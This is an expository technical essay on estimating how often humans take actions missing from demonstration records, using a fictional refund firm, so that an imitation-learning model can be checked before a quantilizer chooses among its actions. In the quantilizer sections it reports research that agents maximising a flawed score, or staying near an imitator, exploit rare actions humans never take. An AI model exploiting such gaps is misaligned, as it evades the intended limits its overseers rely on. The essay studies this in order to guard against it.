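# Estimating how often humans take actions missing from demonstration data, and using the estimate to check an imitator

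## Demonstrations, imitators and the actions nobody performed

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a record of what people did. Any such record is finite, and people sometimes take actions it doesn't contain. A program meant to take each action about as often as people do must therefore give these missing actions some probability, but it is hard to determine how much.

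Statisticians have worked on a version of this problem since the 1940s. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces it to Fisher, Corbet and Williams, who used counts of rare animals to learn about the unobserved part of a population, and to I. J. Good, who used the number of things seen exactly once as evidence about the chance that the next thing will be new. The same methods can help check an imitating program, even on actions missing from its record. The check matters most when a second program will choose among the actions that the first one proposes. Each tool has its own literature, but no published study appears to have combined them and run the whole check in that setting.

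### The basic quantities

A demonstration is one recorded human action in a given kind of situation. An imitator is a model trained on demonstrations to produce actions with the same probabilities as humans. To count actions, the analyst has to treat some of them as the same, and an action type is a class of actions counted as one. For example, refusing a refund is a single action type whether the clerk's letter is three lines long or ten.

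P(a) is the probability that the next human in the situation takes an action of type a, and Q(a) is the probability that the imitator does. Nobody knows P, and the only evidence about it is the n demonstrations, which are n draws from it. Q is easier to study because anyone with access to the imitator can sample from it as often as their resources allow.

The seen set contains the action types that occur at least once in the demonstrations. The unseen set, U, contains all the others. Nobody needs a list of U, which may have no end; it is enough to be able to recognise a new action as new. The missing mass is the total probability humans place on it:

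P(U) = the sum of P(a) over every type a in U.

The imitator's unseen mass, Q(U), is the same sum with Q in place of P. Both depend on the record. Another ten thousand demonstrations would move some types from the unseen set to the seen set, and P(U) would shrink even if human habits stayed the same. Comparing P(U) with Q(U) is only meaningful if both use the same set U.

A fictitious firm can serve as a numerical example for these symbols. Its clerks handle one kind of refund request, in which an item arrived damaged and the customer complained after the deadline. The firm has 10,000 of their decisions on file, which its analysts have sorted into 412 action types.

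| How often the type occurs | Number of types | Decisions they account for |
|---|---|---|
| Once | N1 = 300 | 300 |
| Twice | N2 = 60 | 120 |
| Three times | N3 = 20 | 60 |
| Four times | N4 = 10 | 40 |
| More often ("common types") | 22 | 9,480 |
| Total | 412 | 10,000 |

The 22 common types are expected responses, such as a full refund, store credit or a polite refusal, and they cover almost 95% of the decisions. The 300 types that occur exactly once, the singletons, are unusual responses, such as one clerk's decision to post the customer a tube of glue.

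### Why zero is the wrong answer

The simplest imitator copies the observed frequencies. It gives each singleton a probability of one in 10,000 and everything outside the 412 types a probability of zero. No other assignment fits the record better, but this one implies that the next clerk cannot do anything new. That is hard to believe, because most of the types in the record appeared only once and could easily have been missed.

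If decisions are independent, a type with probability p is absent from all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. *The Statistical Compass* gives the formula for the case where all types are equally likely. An action that one clerk in 10,000 takes has a 37% chance of being missing from the firm's file. The probabilities of rare types also add up. Suppose there are 1,000 other actions a clerk might take, each with probability one in 100,000. Each has about a 90.5% chance of being missing from the file, so about 905 of them will be missing, with a total probability of 0.9%. About one clerk in 110 would then do something to which the frequency-copying imitator gives zero probability.

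Research on text generation has measured how often giving unlikely options zero probability rules out what people actually choose. Language models write by choosing one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and common settings discard all but the most likely tokens at each step. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles through five open models and counted how often the writer's choice was among the discarded tokens. This happened for about 18% of tokens when only the ten most likely were kept, and about 8% when fifty were kept. Options that each looked negligible therefore made up a good part of what people wrote. The parallel with missing actions is loose, because the models ranked these tokens low, but the tokens were not missing from a record.

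### Why a trained imitator gives unseen actions some probability

In practice, few imitators make the mistake of assigning an action a probability of exactly zero. Most modern ones compute a score for each option and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. Because an exponential is never zero, every option gets a probability above zero.

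This holds even for options that cannot occur. A language model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, always cuts a given text the same way, so every other way of cutting it will be absent from the training data however large the data grow. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, point out that the models still give these impossible token strings some probability; a two-word greeting has hundreds of them. Vieira and colleagues remove this stray probability using the tokenizer, which provides an exact rule for telling possible strings from impossible ones, but nobody has such a rule for the actions of clerks.

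Simpler models get the same effect by design. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes additive smoothing, which adds a constant to every count so that unseen events get a little probability, and proves that a simplified version of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, can implement it. Laplace smoothing, the best-known variant, adds one. This makes Q(U) positive but not necessarily accurate, because its value depends on how many action types the modeller lists as conceivable. For the refund data, a list of 1,000 types includes 588 unseen ones, which together receive 588/11,000, or 5.3%. If the list has 100,000 types, the unseen ones receive 90.5%, even though the clerks are the same.

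An imitator that matched humans well would need a positive Q(U). Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove this for language models, with statements in place of actions. They use Kalai and Vempala's notion of calibration, which groups all the items to which the model gives the same probability and requires that this probability equal the average of their true probabilities. If the missing mass is above zero, at least one unseen item has a positive true probability. The average for its group is then positive too, and so is the probability the model gives it.

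Under the same definition, a model can be calibrated and still give weight to things that never happen, because any item in that group whose true probability is zero receives the same positive number. Das and Srivastava prove that a model which gives any probability to unseen statements very probably gives some to false ones, provided that true statements are few and that the data contain no hint of which unseen statements are true. The second condition is too strict for most records of behaviour. A refund file, for example, contains hints that an unusual discount is more likely than a payment of ten times the purchase price.

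However, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an imitator in an unfamiliar situation must give non-negligible probability to many actions its demonstrators would never take, because the data are not enough to rule them out. Their theorems concern an idealised Bayesian imitator, but they also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The model kept giving probability to simple behaviours, and an agent trained to stay close to the model exploited this.

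### Quantilizers

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action can behave badly when the score is flawed. If the refund firm scored decisions by predicted customer satisfaction, for example, paying the customer ten times the purchase price would score very well. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as a milder alternative. It picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by the score. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, suggests a base distribution of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them.

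The procedure is as follows. Sort the actions by score. Starting from the best, keep actions until their base probabilities add up to q, and discard the rest. Then divide the kept probabilities by q so that they sum to one. If the last action kept would overshoot, it gets only what is needed to reach one. Write B(a) for the base probability of an action and R(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. For every action,

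R(a) ≤ B(a)/q.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, states as a lemma that quantilization makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the cost of an action that the score leaves out. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and adding over all actions gives a bound on expected harm. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of acting from the base distribution, or ten times for a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth. The designers don't need to know c, because the bound holds for every cost function, including costs they never thought of. It does require that the omitted consequences be costs. Carey shows that if they can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, any quantilizer with q below 1 loses its guarantee.

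### From the human distribution to the imitator

With B = P the bound is useful. The firm has tolerated the average cost of the clerks' own decisions for years, and it may be able to tolerate a known multiple of that cost. But the firm has only 10,000 draws from P, so it cannot build a quantilizer on P and builds one on Q instead. The inequality still holds, but it now limits the quantilizer's cost to a multiple of what the imitator's actions would cost, which the firm has no experience with. Carey lists the lack of access to the base distribution itself among the errors that may undermine the theory in practice.

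A theorem in the same paper, credited to Taylor, shows how bad this can get. It divides an agent's true performance into an explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit reward, which they did not. The only assumption about the implicit reward is that demonstrators receive at least −k on average, for some k. Under this assumption, if a strategy gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under the demonstration distribution, its worst-case performance has no lower bound.

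The proof uses an action that the demonstrators never take. Its implicit reward is −m, and the implicit reward of everything else is zero. The demonstrators' average is then zero however large m is, so the assumption about them holds. The strategy's average is −m times its probability of taking the action. If that probability is one in a million and m is one billion, the expected loss is 1,000, and m can be even larger.

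The application to imitators is inferred from the theorem, not part of it. Suppose Q assigns the tenfold payment a positive probability and P assigns it zero. If the payment scores high enough to pass the quantilizer's cutoff, the quantilizer makes it with positive probability, and the theorem applies.

The result is a worst case that assumes harm has no limit. If the firm's payment system blocks any loss above a sum C, the actions humans never take can add at most C times the quantilizer's probability of taking one of them to the expected loss. The theorem also requires the human probability of an action to be exactly zero, which no record can establish. The unseen set can include both actions that no clerk would ever take and actions that a clerk takes once in 100,000 decisions, and a record of 10,000 decisions can't distinguish them.

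A good fit in training does not rule the problem out either. Cohen and colleagues give a counterexample using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose humans never take a certain action, while the imitator and an agent built on it each take it 1% of the time. The divergence from humans to imitator, which training makes small, is about 0.01. The divergence from agent to imitator is zero, but the divergence from agent to humans is infinite.

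One solution is to let the imitator ask for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimums usually sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the human to act. In a simulated toy problem, it asked an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, over 20 runs. The design needs a human to be available, and its guarantees assume that the demonstrator's true policy is among the candidates the imitator starts with. An ordinary imitator can't ask for help, so it has to assign the remaining probability to actions.

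### Three separate questions

Suppose the firm worries that clerks may send refunds to a card other than the one used for the purchase, a known route for fraud. The firm is asking about one action type, which it named in advance, and the absence of that action from the 10,000 decisions on file is direct evidence that it is rare.

The missing mass, P(U), is the probability that a clerk's action falls outside the 412 types. No single action outside those types can be more frequent than P(U), but many rare actions can add up to a much higher rate, as with the thousand actions at one in 100,000 each, which together made up 1%. The Good-Turing estimate of P(U) is the share of demonstrations that are singletons, actions that appear only once.

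Checking whether the imitator's probabilities match the human ones requires Q as well as P, and the check for a single action is separate from the check for the total. An imitator could have Q(U) equal to P(U) but assign all of that probability to tenfold payments, or it could be right about the second card and wrong about the total by a factor of ten. In the token data, the totals did agree. When the models kept their fifty most likely tokens, the discarded ones held about 8% of the models' probability and accounted for about 8% of the human writers' choices. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that such a match does not by itself establish that the models are calibrated.

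## Deciding which actions count as the same and which demonstrations can be pooled

The refund firm's analysts defined its 412 action types. Another team could sort the same 10,000 decisions into 50 types or 9,000, which would change the number of singletons and therefore the estimate of the missing mass. The analysts also decided which requests count as the same kind of situation and treated each decision as independent of the rest. Every estimate of the missing mass depends on these choices.

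### One record, three codings

A coding is a rule that assigns every action to a type. The table shows three codings of twenty of the clerks' letters, with the Good-Turing estimate for each in the last column.

| Coding | Types, and how often each occurs | Singletons | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | One template letter, sent twice; 18 other letters, once each | 18 | 90% |
| Intended act | Full refund 7, store credit 5, refusal 4, replacement 2, refund to a different card 1, tube of glue 1 | 2 | 10% |
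| Broad category | Gives money 8, gives something else 8, gives nothing 4 | 0 | 0% |

Each estimate is reasonable for its own question. The next letter will probably not match any earlier letter word for word, but it will certainly give the customer money, something else or nothing.

Exact wording is too fine for checking an imitator. Clerks write a new string about 90% of the time, but an imitator that announced tenfold refunds in freshly worded letters might do so about as often, and the two totals would roughly agree. The broad categories are too coarse. They count a refund to a different card, the known route for fraud, as giving money, which the record contains eight times. An imitator could therefore send every refund to a different card and still have an unseen mass of zero. The middle coding can also hide errors if it is defined too loosely. If "full refund" covers any payment of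 at least the purchase price, a tenfold payment counts as seen.

Merging types can lower the missing mass but not raise it, because a merged type is absent from the record only if every type that went into it is absent. The singleton count can't rise either, because a merged type that occurs once contains exactly one type that occurs once. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) conclude in *Blind-Spot Mass* that the missing mass under a coarse coding is only a lower bound on the missing mass under a finer one.

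Pal and colleagues tried this on recordings from motion sensors that two people wore, cut into 1,533 short windows. Coding by activity alone gave 14 types, adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity gave 78. As the coding became finer, the share of probability in types with few windows grew. With an even finer coding, about 95% of the probability was in types with fewer than five windows. They computed these shares from observed frequencies, so the figures describe rare types, not unseen ones.

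They also define a version that weights each type by how much is at stake. The weighting helps only if the coding keeps dangerous acts separate from others. If the coding puts refunds to a different card under "gives money", they get the same weight as everything else of that type.

### Automatic codings

An automatic rule based on wording is faster than sorting thousands of actions by hand. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) used such a rule in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* to estimate how many useful instruction fragments their search for better prompts had not yet found. For each of several benchmarks, they had language models generate 180 fragments in three runs of 60. They counted two fragments as the same if their word overlap (shared words divided by distinct words across both) reached a threshold.

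With a threshold of 0.5, nearly every fragment was its own type and the singleton share stayed near 1. With a threshold of 0.25, the same data suggested a limited supply, from about 191 types on HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, to about 550 on IFBench, which tests instruction-following. Spangher and colleagues conclude that whether the supply looks nearly exhausted depends on how the fragments are coded, not on the task. They also note that word overlap counts paraphrases as separate types, which inflates the singleton count, so they treat their curves as upper bounds on novelty.

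For the refund firm, the rule could merge different actions and separate equivalent ones. "Refund the card used for the purchase" and "refund a card not used for the purchase" share six of eight distinct words, an overlap of 0.75, so either threshold would merge a routine refund with a possibly fraudulent one. "Send the money back" and "refund the customer" can mean the same thing but share only one word of six, so the rule would count them as different actions.

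### Distances instead of types

Some actions, such as the sum a clerk pays out, have no natural types. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) replaces types with a distance and a radius r. An action counts as seen if it lies within r of a recorded one, and the missing mass is the probability that the next action is unseen. The Good-Turing estimate becomes the share of recorded actions that have no other recorded action within r. For independent demonstrations, the estimate's root-mean-square error is at most √(7/n).

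The results are weaker than for types, because two payments that are both close to a third may not be close to each other. With a radius of €5, for example, €40 and €48 are both close to €44 but not to each other. The payments therefore don't fall into separate groups that an analyst could count. For ordinary types, the probability of a large estimation error shrinks exponentially as the record grows. Maurer has no such guarantee for the distance version and suspects there may be none.

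He also proves that the average missing mass over all possible records of size n can be impossible to estimate well. In a version of his example that uses letters, nearly all letters are more than r apart, but one bland template is within r of every letter. Every letter therefore counts as seen if the record contains the template, and almost every letter counts as unseen if it doesn't. When both cases are equally likely, the average can't be estimated well from one record.

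Checking an imitator requires the missing mass for the particular record being used, which Maurer's estimator tracks. The example still matters for choosing a distance, because a single bland letter in the record could make a dangerous letter count as seen.

Maurer's bound on how much the missing mass varies between records can weaken as the number of dimensions grows. The bound depends on how many recorded actions can lie within r of one point while staying more than r from each other. That number is at most 2 for sums of money and at most 5 for points on a map, but the general limit for D dimensions is 3^D. Programs often represent a text as a list of hundreds of numbers, which makes the limit too large to be useful. The number may be smaller for real data, because it depends on where the data lie as well as on D.

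### Which situations to pool

The probability P(a) is defined for a given kind of situation, so analysts have to group situations as well as actions. No two refund requests are identical. If the analysts treated each request as its own situation, every situation would contain a single decision. Each decision would then be a singleton, and the estimate would be 100% whatever the clerks did.

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Forking*, make the same point about text while studying why some language models overfit when they train repeatedly on the same material. Their situations are contexts, the last two or three tokens of a text, and their actions are the tokens that follow. Most contexts are too rare to support an estimate of their own, so they pool contexts that occur equally often. The chance that a context seen F times will next be followed by something new is estimated from the contexts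 seen F + 1 times:

f(F) ≈ N1(F+1) / [(F+1) × n(F+1)].

Here n(F+1) is the number of contexts seen exactly F + 1 times, and N1(F+1) is the number of continuations that occurred once in their own context, added up over those contexts. Both counts use F + 1 because setting aside one occurrence of a context for the test leaves F.

Suppose 200 kinds of request each occur exactly twice in the firm's file, and for 60 of them the two clerks acted differently. Those 60 kinds contribute 120 singletons out of 400 decisions. The estimate is therefore that a clerk handling a kind of request seen once before will do something new 30% of the time.

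Yu and colleagues tested the formula by counting contexts in about 50 million tokens and measuring novelty on another 49 million. For two-token contexts seen once, the formula estimated 70% novelty, while the measured value was 79%. Across contexts seen up to 1,000 times, the estimates were 86% to 94% of the measured values. The derivation assumes that occurrences are independent, but in natural text they aren't. Differences between the two bodies of text can't fully explain the low estimates, because a similar shortfall appeared when they split the training text in two. In a check on an imitator, such underestimates would make an accurate imitator appear to give unseen actions too much probability.

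Treating different situations as one can hide the fact that an act is missing from one of them. For example, clerks may routinely replace a broken mug without asking for it back but never do so for a laptop. If the analysts pool mugs and laptops, the act counts as seen for both. They can avoid this by defining each type as a pair of a situation and an act, although that produces more types and more singletons.

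### New situations and new actions

Research on imitation learning has also studied the missing mass of situations. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) analyses tasks of H steps with S possible states, in which the learner has N complete demonstrations by an expert. In behaviour cloning, the learner copies the expert's action wherever the demonstrations contain one. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, the learner makes errors only in states that no demonstration reached at that step.

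The states missing from N demonstrations have an expected total probability of at most S/(eN), because each of the S states contributes p(1 − p)^N on average, where p is its probability, and this is at most 1/(eN). With 1,000 states and 10,000 demonstrations, the total is at most 3.7%. Because one mistake can spoil all the remaining steps of an H-step episode, the loss in total reward can reach the order of SH²/N. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on that order in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert what to do during N practice episodes.

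For an expert who, like a clerk, doesn't always do the same thing, Rajaraman and colleagues analyse a learner that copies the observed frequencies in visited states and acts at random elsewhere. The bound grows only by a factor of log N. Like the frequency-copying imitator, this learner gives zero probability to every unseen action in a familiar state, yet its average reward is close to the expert's. The bound assumes that each step yields a reward between 0 and 1, and actions that people rarely take have little effect on such an average. A learner can therefore do well on average reward and still make serious errors about unseen actions.

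If each type is a pair of a situation and an act, the missing mass is the probability of a new situation plus the probability of a familiar situation with an act that is new there. The S/N bound covers only the first probability.

### Habits and sequences

Hsu (2025) states in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* that Good-Turing estimation assumes independent demonstrations from a single distribution. It needs this assumption because it uses each demonstration in turn as a stand-in for the next action. Demonstrations from a person with habits violate it.

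*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) shows how far off the estimate can be. In its example, each of n recorded actions repeats the one before it with probability 1 − p and is otherwise a fresh draw from k equally likely types, where k is much larger than n. Suppose p is 1%, n is 10,000 and k is a million. The record then contains about 100 fresh draws and so about 100 types, which means an independent new draw has a 99.99% chance of being a type missing from the record. But an action is a singleton only if it differs from both of its neighbours. Only about one action in 10,000 does, so the Good-Turing estimate is about 0.01%. A longer record doesn't help if k remains much larger than n.

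The chance that the next action in the same sequence will be new is a different quantity, about 1% in this example. *Next-token functional estimation* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2026) estimates this quantity. It would be relevant to an imitator that takes over from one clerk in the middle of a shift. For an imitator of clerks in general, the relevant quantity is the chance that an independent draw will be new.

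Both groups of researchers correct the estimate by ignoring each action's neighbours. In the version by Pananjady and colleagues, an action counts as new if its type does not occur in the record outside a window around it. A window that contains only the action itself gives the ordinary Good-Turing estimate. The window has to be long compared with the mixing time T, roughly the number of steps after which the sequence barely depends on where it started. For a record of n actions, the mean squared error is then of order T/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the record is about as informative as n/T independent demonstrations.

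Nakul and colleagues leave out only the actions that follow, and cover a wider class of sequences. They also prove that no estimator of their quantity can do better than order T/n. In their simulations of sequences with repeated blocks, choosing too long a window did no harm, while the ordinary estimate failed to converge as the record grew. For actions described by a single number, they extend the method to Maurer's kind of distance.

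These guarantees require the dependence between decisions to fade over time, but a clerk's habits may last for years. A natural extension is to leave out people instead of windows, counting a decision as new if no other clerk took that type of action. No published analysis appears to cover this version for demonstrations, but the reasoning is the same. Suppose the firm's 10,000 decisions come from 50 clerks with 200 decisions each, and every type that occurs two, three or four times is one clerk's private habit. Then 300 + 120 + 60 + 40 = 520 decisions have a type that nobody else used. The estimated rate of new actions for a new clerk is therefore 5.2%, compared with 3% from the singletons alone.

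The same treatment applies to held-out demonstrations, which are the human actions that analysts use neither to define the seen set nor to train the imitator. If the firm sets aside decisions at random, most clerks will have decisions on both sides of the split, and their habits will make the held-out set look familiar. The firm can avoid this by setting aside all the decisions of some clerks. For tasks that unfold over many steps, it should also keep each episode on one side of the split.

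Ignoring such groups also makes estimates look more certain than they are. Spangher and colleagues collected their prompt fragments in batches, and they point out that shuffling the pooled fragments does not make them independent. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the pooled data gave an estimate of 337 types in total. Leaving out one run at a time gave estimates from 159 to 498, and resampling whole runs gave a lower limit of 23. The lower limit for the singleton share was zero. The sensor data of Pal and colleagues have a similar problem because the 1,533 windows come from only two people and each window overlaps the next by half.

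Pooling also assumes that the source of the demonstrations stays the same. On HotpotQA, the estimated number of types rose from 337 to 1,061 when Spangher and colleagues generated the fragments with a stronger model. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, stress that Good-Turing estimation describes only the fixed distribution behind a given batch. If the firm changed its refund policy in March, a file covering the whole year mixes two sets of habits, and only one of them is current.

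### Fixing the coding in advance

P(U) and Q(U) both depend on the coding, so an analyst who has seen the imitator's output can make them agree by merging types until both are close to zero. The analyst may do this in good faith, because each merger can look sensible on its own. The firm can guard against this by fixing the coding before anyone samples from the imitator. The following rules are inferred from the results above, since no published protocol for the whole check appears to exist.

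- Put two actions in the same type only if the firm would accept either in place of the other. Give acts that could do serious harm their own types, even if no clerk has ever performed them, and include the amount and the recipient in the definition of a payment.
- Write the rule so that it can classify actions nobody has seen yet. The people who apply it should not know whether a clerk or the imitator produced the action.
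- Name one coding as the main one, and choose a finer and a coarser one to report beside it. If the verdict on the imitator differs between them, report that too.
- Decide which situations and which dates to pool, and choose the held-out clerks or episodes.
- If the imitator does something that the rule can't classify, amend the rule and recode the clerks' decisions as well. Then repeat the comparison on held-out demonstrations that played no part in the amendment.

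## Bounding the human rate of an action named in advance

Before anyone samples from the imitator, the refund firm asks how often its clerks answer a late complaint by deleting the customer's record. No clerk did this in the 10,000 decisions on file. That count of zero rules out high rates, but it doesn't show that no clerk would ever do it.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a clerk deletes the record in any one decision. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which (1 − p)^n, the probability that n independent decisions all lack the act, falls to 5%:

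(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. For the firm, the exact limit is 0.0002995 and the rule gives 0.0003, or three decisions in 10,000. The rule always gives a slightly higher limit than the exact one, which is the safe direction for an error. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the limit becomes 4.6/n, or 0.00046.

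The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit. If clerks delete records at a rate of 0.0003 or more, the chance that a file of 10,000 decisions contains no deletion is at most 5%. So a firm that applies the rule to an action it chose beforehand will set the limit too low at most 5% of the time.

Doctors use the rule for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical guide, adds that a reader of such reports should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the complication. The same question applies to the refund file. If deleting a customer's record also removes the decision from the file, the count will be zero however often clerks do it. If the file records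 half of the deletions, 3/n limits only the rate of recorded deletions, and the limit on the true rate doubles to 0.0006.

Habits weaken the limit much more. Suppose 50 clerks made the decisions, and each either deletes records routinely or never does. The file then contains only 50 independent trials, and the exact formula with n = 50 gives a limit of 5.8%. Up to 5.8% of clerks in general could have the habit, even though none of these 50 does.

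Using an upper limit on the human rate makes a check on an imitator more lenient, because a higher human rate allows a higher imitator rate. This differs from surgery, where quoting the upper limit is cautious because it reminds people that the risk may be above zero. An imitator that deletes records at a rate of 0.00029 passes the check, even if no clerk would ever delete one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes more generally that a 95% upper bound chosen to be conservative may backfire in later calculations. Small records make the check even more lenient, since 100 decisions without a deletion give a limit of 3%. Drug regulators require the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make some of them look more frequent than they are.

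### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession estimates the rate instead of bounding it. With k possible types, the rule, also known as add-one or Laplace smoothing, gives each unseen type a probability of 1/(n + k) after n observations. Ristad (1995), in *A Natural Law of Succession*, notes that Laplace proved the rule correct under a uniform prior, which treats every way of dividing the probability among the k types as equally plausible.

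The estimate depends on k. If the firm distinguishes only two types, deleting the record and not deleting it, the estimated rate of deletion is 1/10,002, or about 0.0001. With 1,000 types it is 0.00009, and with 100,000 it is 0.000009. The highest estimate is eleven times the lowest, although the evidence about deletion is the same in each case. Listing more conceivable actions lowers the estimated rate of each unseen action but raises their combined rate.

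Adding a different constant doesn't solve this. Ristad mentions one-half as the most widely recommended alternative, and with two types it cuts the estimate for deletion to 0.00005. Ristad's own rule gives the unseen types a total of t(t + 1)/(n² + n + 2t), where t is the number of types seen. That total doesn't depend on k, but for the firm's 412 types it comes to 0.17%, compared with 3% from the singletons. Ristad also divides the total equally among the unseen types, so the estimate for each one still depends on how many there are.

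The rule of three avoids the problem because it uses only two outcomes, the act and its absence. With two types, Laplace's method gives nearly the same bound. Under its uniform prior, after n decisions without a deletion, the probability that the deletion rate p exceeds x is (1 − x)^(n+1), and setting this to 5% gives an x of almost exactly 3/n. The figures 0.0001 and 0.0003 differ because the first is Laplace's average value of p and the second is a value that p has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

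### Choosing the action after seeing the imitator's output

The rule of three fails if the analyst chooses the action by searching the imitator's output for one that is missing from the demonstration data.

Suppose clerks at another firm have 200 unusual responses and use each one once in 2,000 decisions. A given response should appear about five times in a file of 10,000 decisions, and the chance that it is missing is 0.67%. The chance that at least one of the 200 is missing is 74%. A perfectly accurate imitator gives each response a probability of 0.0005. If the analyst samples from the imitator and draws a response that is missing from the file, the analyst will conclude from the rule that clerks use it at a rate below 0.0003, and so that the imitator gives it too much probability. This error is possible with about three files in four, instead of one in twenty.

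The rule limits the chance that one particular action is missing by bad luck, but the analyst has searched 200 actions for one that is. Statisticians call the general problem selective inference, which Benjamini (2020), in *Selective Inference*, calls "the silent killer of replicability".

The analyst can pick an action from the imitator's output and then look for it in held-out demonstrations. Because these demonstrations played no part in the choice, the action counts as named in advance. If it appears in none of 2,000 held-out demonstrations, its human rate is below 0.0015 (3/2,000) with 95% confidence.

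### Applying the rule to all unseen actions at once

The 3/n rule also does not apply to the whole unseen set, so it does not show that the missing mass is below 3/n, even though no decision on file falls in that set.

Suppose humans choose among 10,000 equally likely actions, and the record has 1,000 demonstrations. Each action is missing from the record with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90.5%, so unseen actions have on average 90.5% of the total human probability. As a limit on that total, 3/n is 0.3%, which is too low by a factor of about 300.

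The unseen set contains, by definition, only actions missing from the record, so its count would be zero whatever humans did. The zero count is therefore not evidence about the set's total probability, which has to be estimated from other information, such as the number of singletons.

The firm can use a broad category if it defines the category in advance. "Any act that destroys customer data" may cover thousands of action types, but the file could have contained one of them. If it contains none, their combined human rate is below 3/n.

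### Listing several actions in advance

The firm may want a separate limit for each of k actions. It can draw up the list beforehand and allow each action a share α/k of the total error probability α, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Replacing 0.05 with α/k in the derivation of the rule of three gives

p ≈ ln(k/α)/n.

The chance that any of the k limits is too low is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is α. This is the Bonferroni correction. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of k, it rises slowly as the list gets longer. For the firm's 10,000 decisions, the limit is 0.0003 for one action, 0.0007 for 50 and 0.001 for 1,000.

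The number k has to include the listed actions that did appear in the file. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* that counting only the missing ones makes the limit fail too often. For the 200 unusual responses, the limit is 0.0003 when one is missing (k = 1) and only 0.00046 when five are missing (k = 5). Both are below the true rate of 0.0005, so counting only the missing responses gives a wrong limit in about three files in four. With k = 200, the limit is 0.00083, which is above the true rate.

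If none of the listed actions appears in the file, the firm can get a smaller upper limit by treating the whole list as one category. The actions' combined rate is then below 3/n, and so is each separate rate. The firm should decide which of the two statements it will make before looking at the file, or allow half of the 5% for each.

### Painsky's limit for actions nobody listed

An imitator may do something that nobody thought to list. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, derives an upper limit on M, the probability of the most likely unseen action, without needing a list. If M is below the limit, so is the probability of every other unseen action.

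Such a limit is possible because probabilities sum to one. At most 100 actions can have a probability of 1% or more, however many are conceivable, and only those could exceed a limit of 1%. Painsky's derivation has four steps.

1. **Replace the maximum with a sum.** The maximum is awkward to work with. For any number r ≥ 1, let M_r be the sum of P(a)^r over all unseen actions. One of its terms is M^r and none is negative, so M is at most the r-th root of M_r, a quantity called the r-norm. With r = 1 this is just the missing mass, which can be close to 100% even if every action is rare. A higher power shrinks small probabilities more than large ones, so the most likely action counts for more of the sum.
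2. **Average over possible records.** An action is missing from the record with probability (1 − P(a))^n. The average of M_r is therefore the sum, over all actions, of P(a)^r (1 − P(a))^n.
3. **Find the worst case.** Nobody knows P, so Painsky looks for the distribution that makes this average as large as possible. Each term is P(a) multiplied by P(a)^(r−1) (1 − P(a))^n. Since the P(a) sum to one, the sum is a weighted average of the second factor and can't exceed that factor's highest value. The highest value occurs at the probability w = (r − 1)/(r − 1 + n), and the sum reaches it when every possible action has probability w.
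4. **Apply Markov's inequality.** A quantity that is never negative reaches 1/α times its average with probability at most α. At 95% confidence, M_r is therefore below 20 times its worst-case average.

Taking the r-th root gives the limit:

M < [w^(r−1) (1 − w)^n / α]^(1/r).

Every r gives a valid limit, so the analyst can use the r that gives the lowest one. This is not selection after the fact, because the calculation uses only n and α. For 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, some of the values are:

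| r | Limit on M |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.086 |
| 5 | 0.0099 |
| 9 | 0.0078 |
| 20 | 0.0103 |

At r = 9, the worst-case probability w is 8/1,008, or 1/126, so the worst case is 126 equally likely actions. The average of M_9 is then at most (1/126)^8 × (125/126)^1,000, or about 5.5 × 10^(−21). Multiplying by 20 and taking the ninth root gives a limit of 0.0078, compared with 0.003 for a single action named in advance. For the firm's 10,000 decisions, the best r is 11 and the limit is 0.00099, compared with 0.0003 for a single action named in advance.

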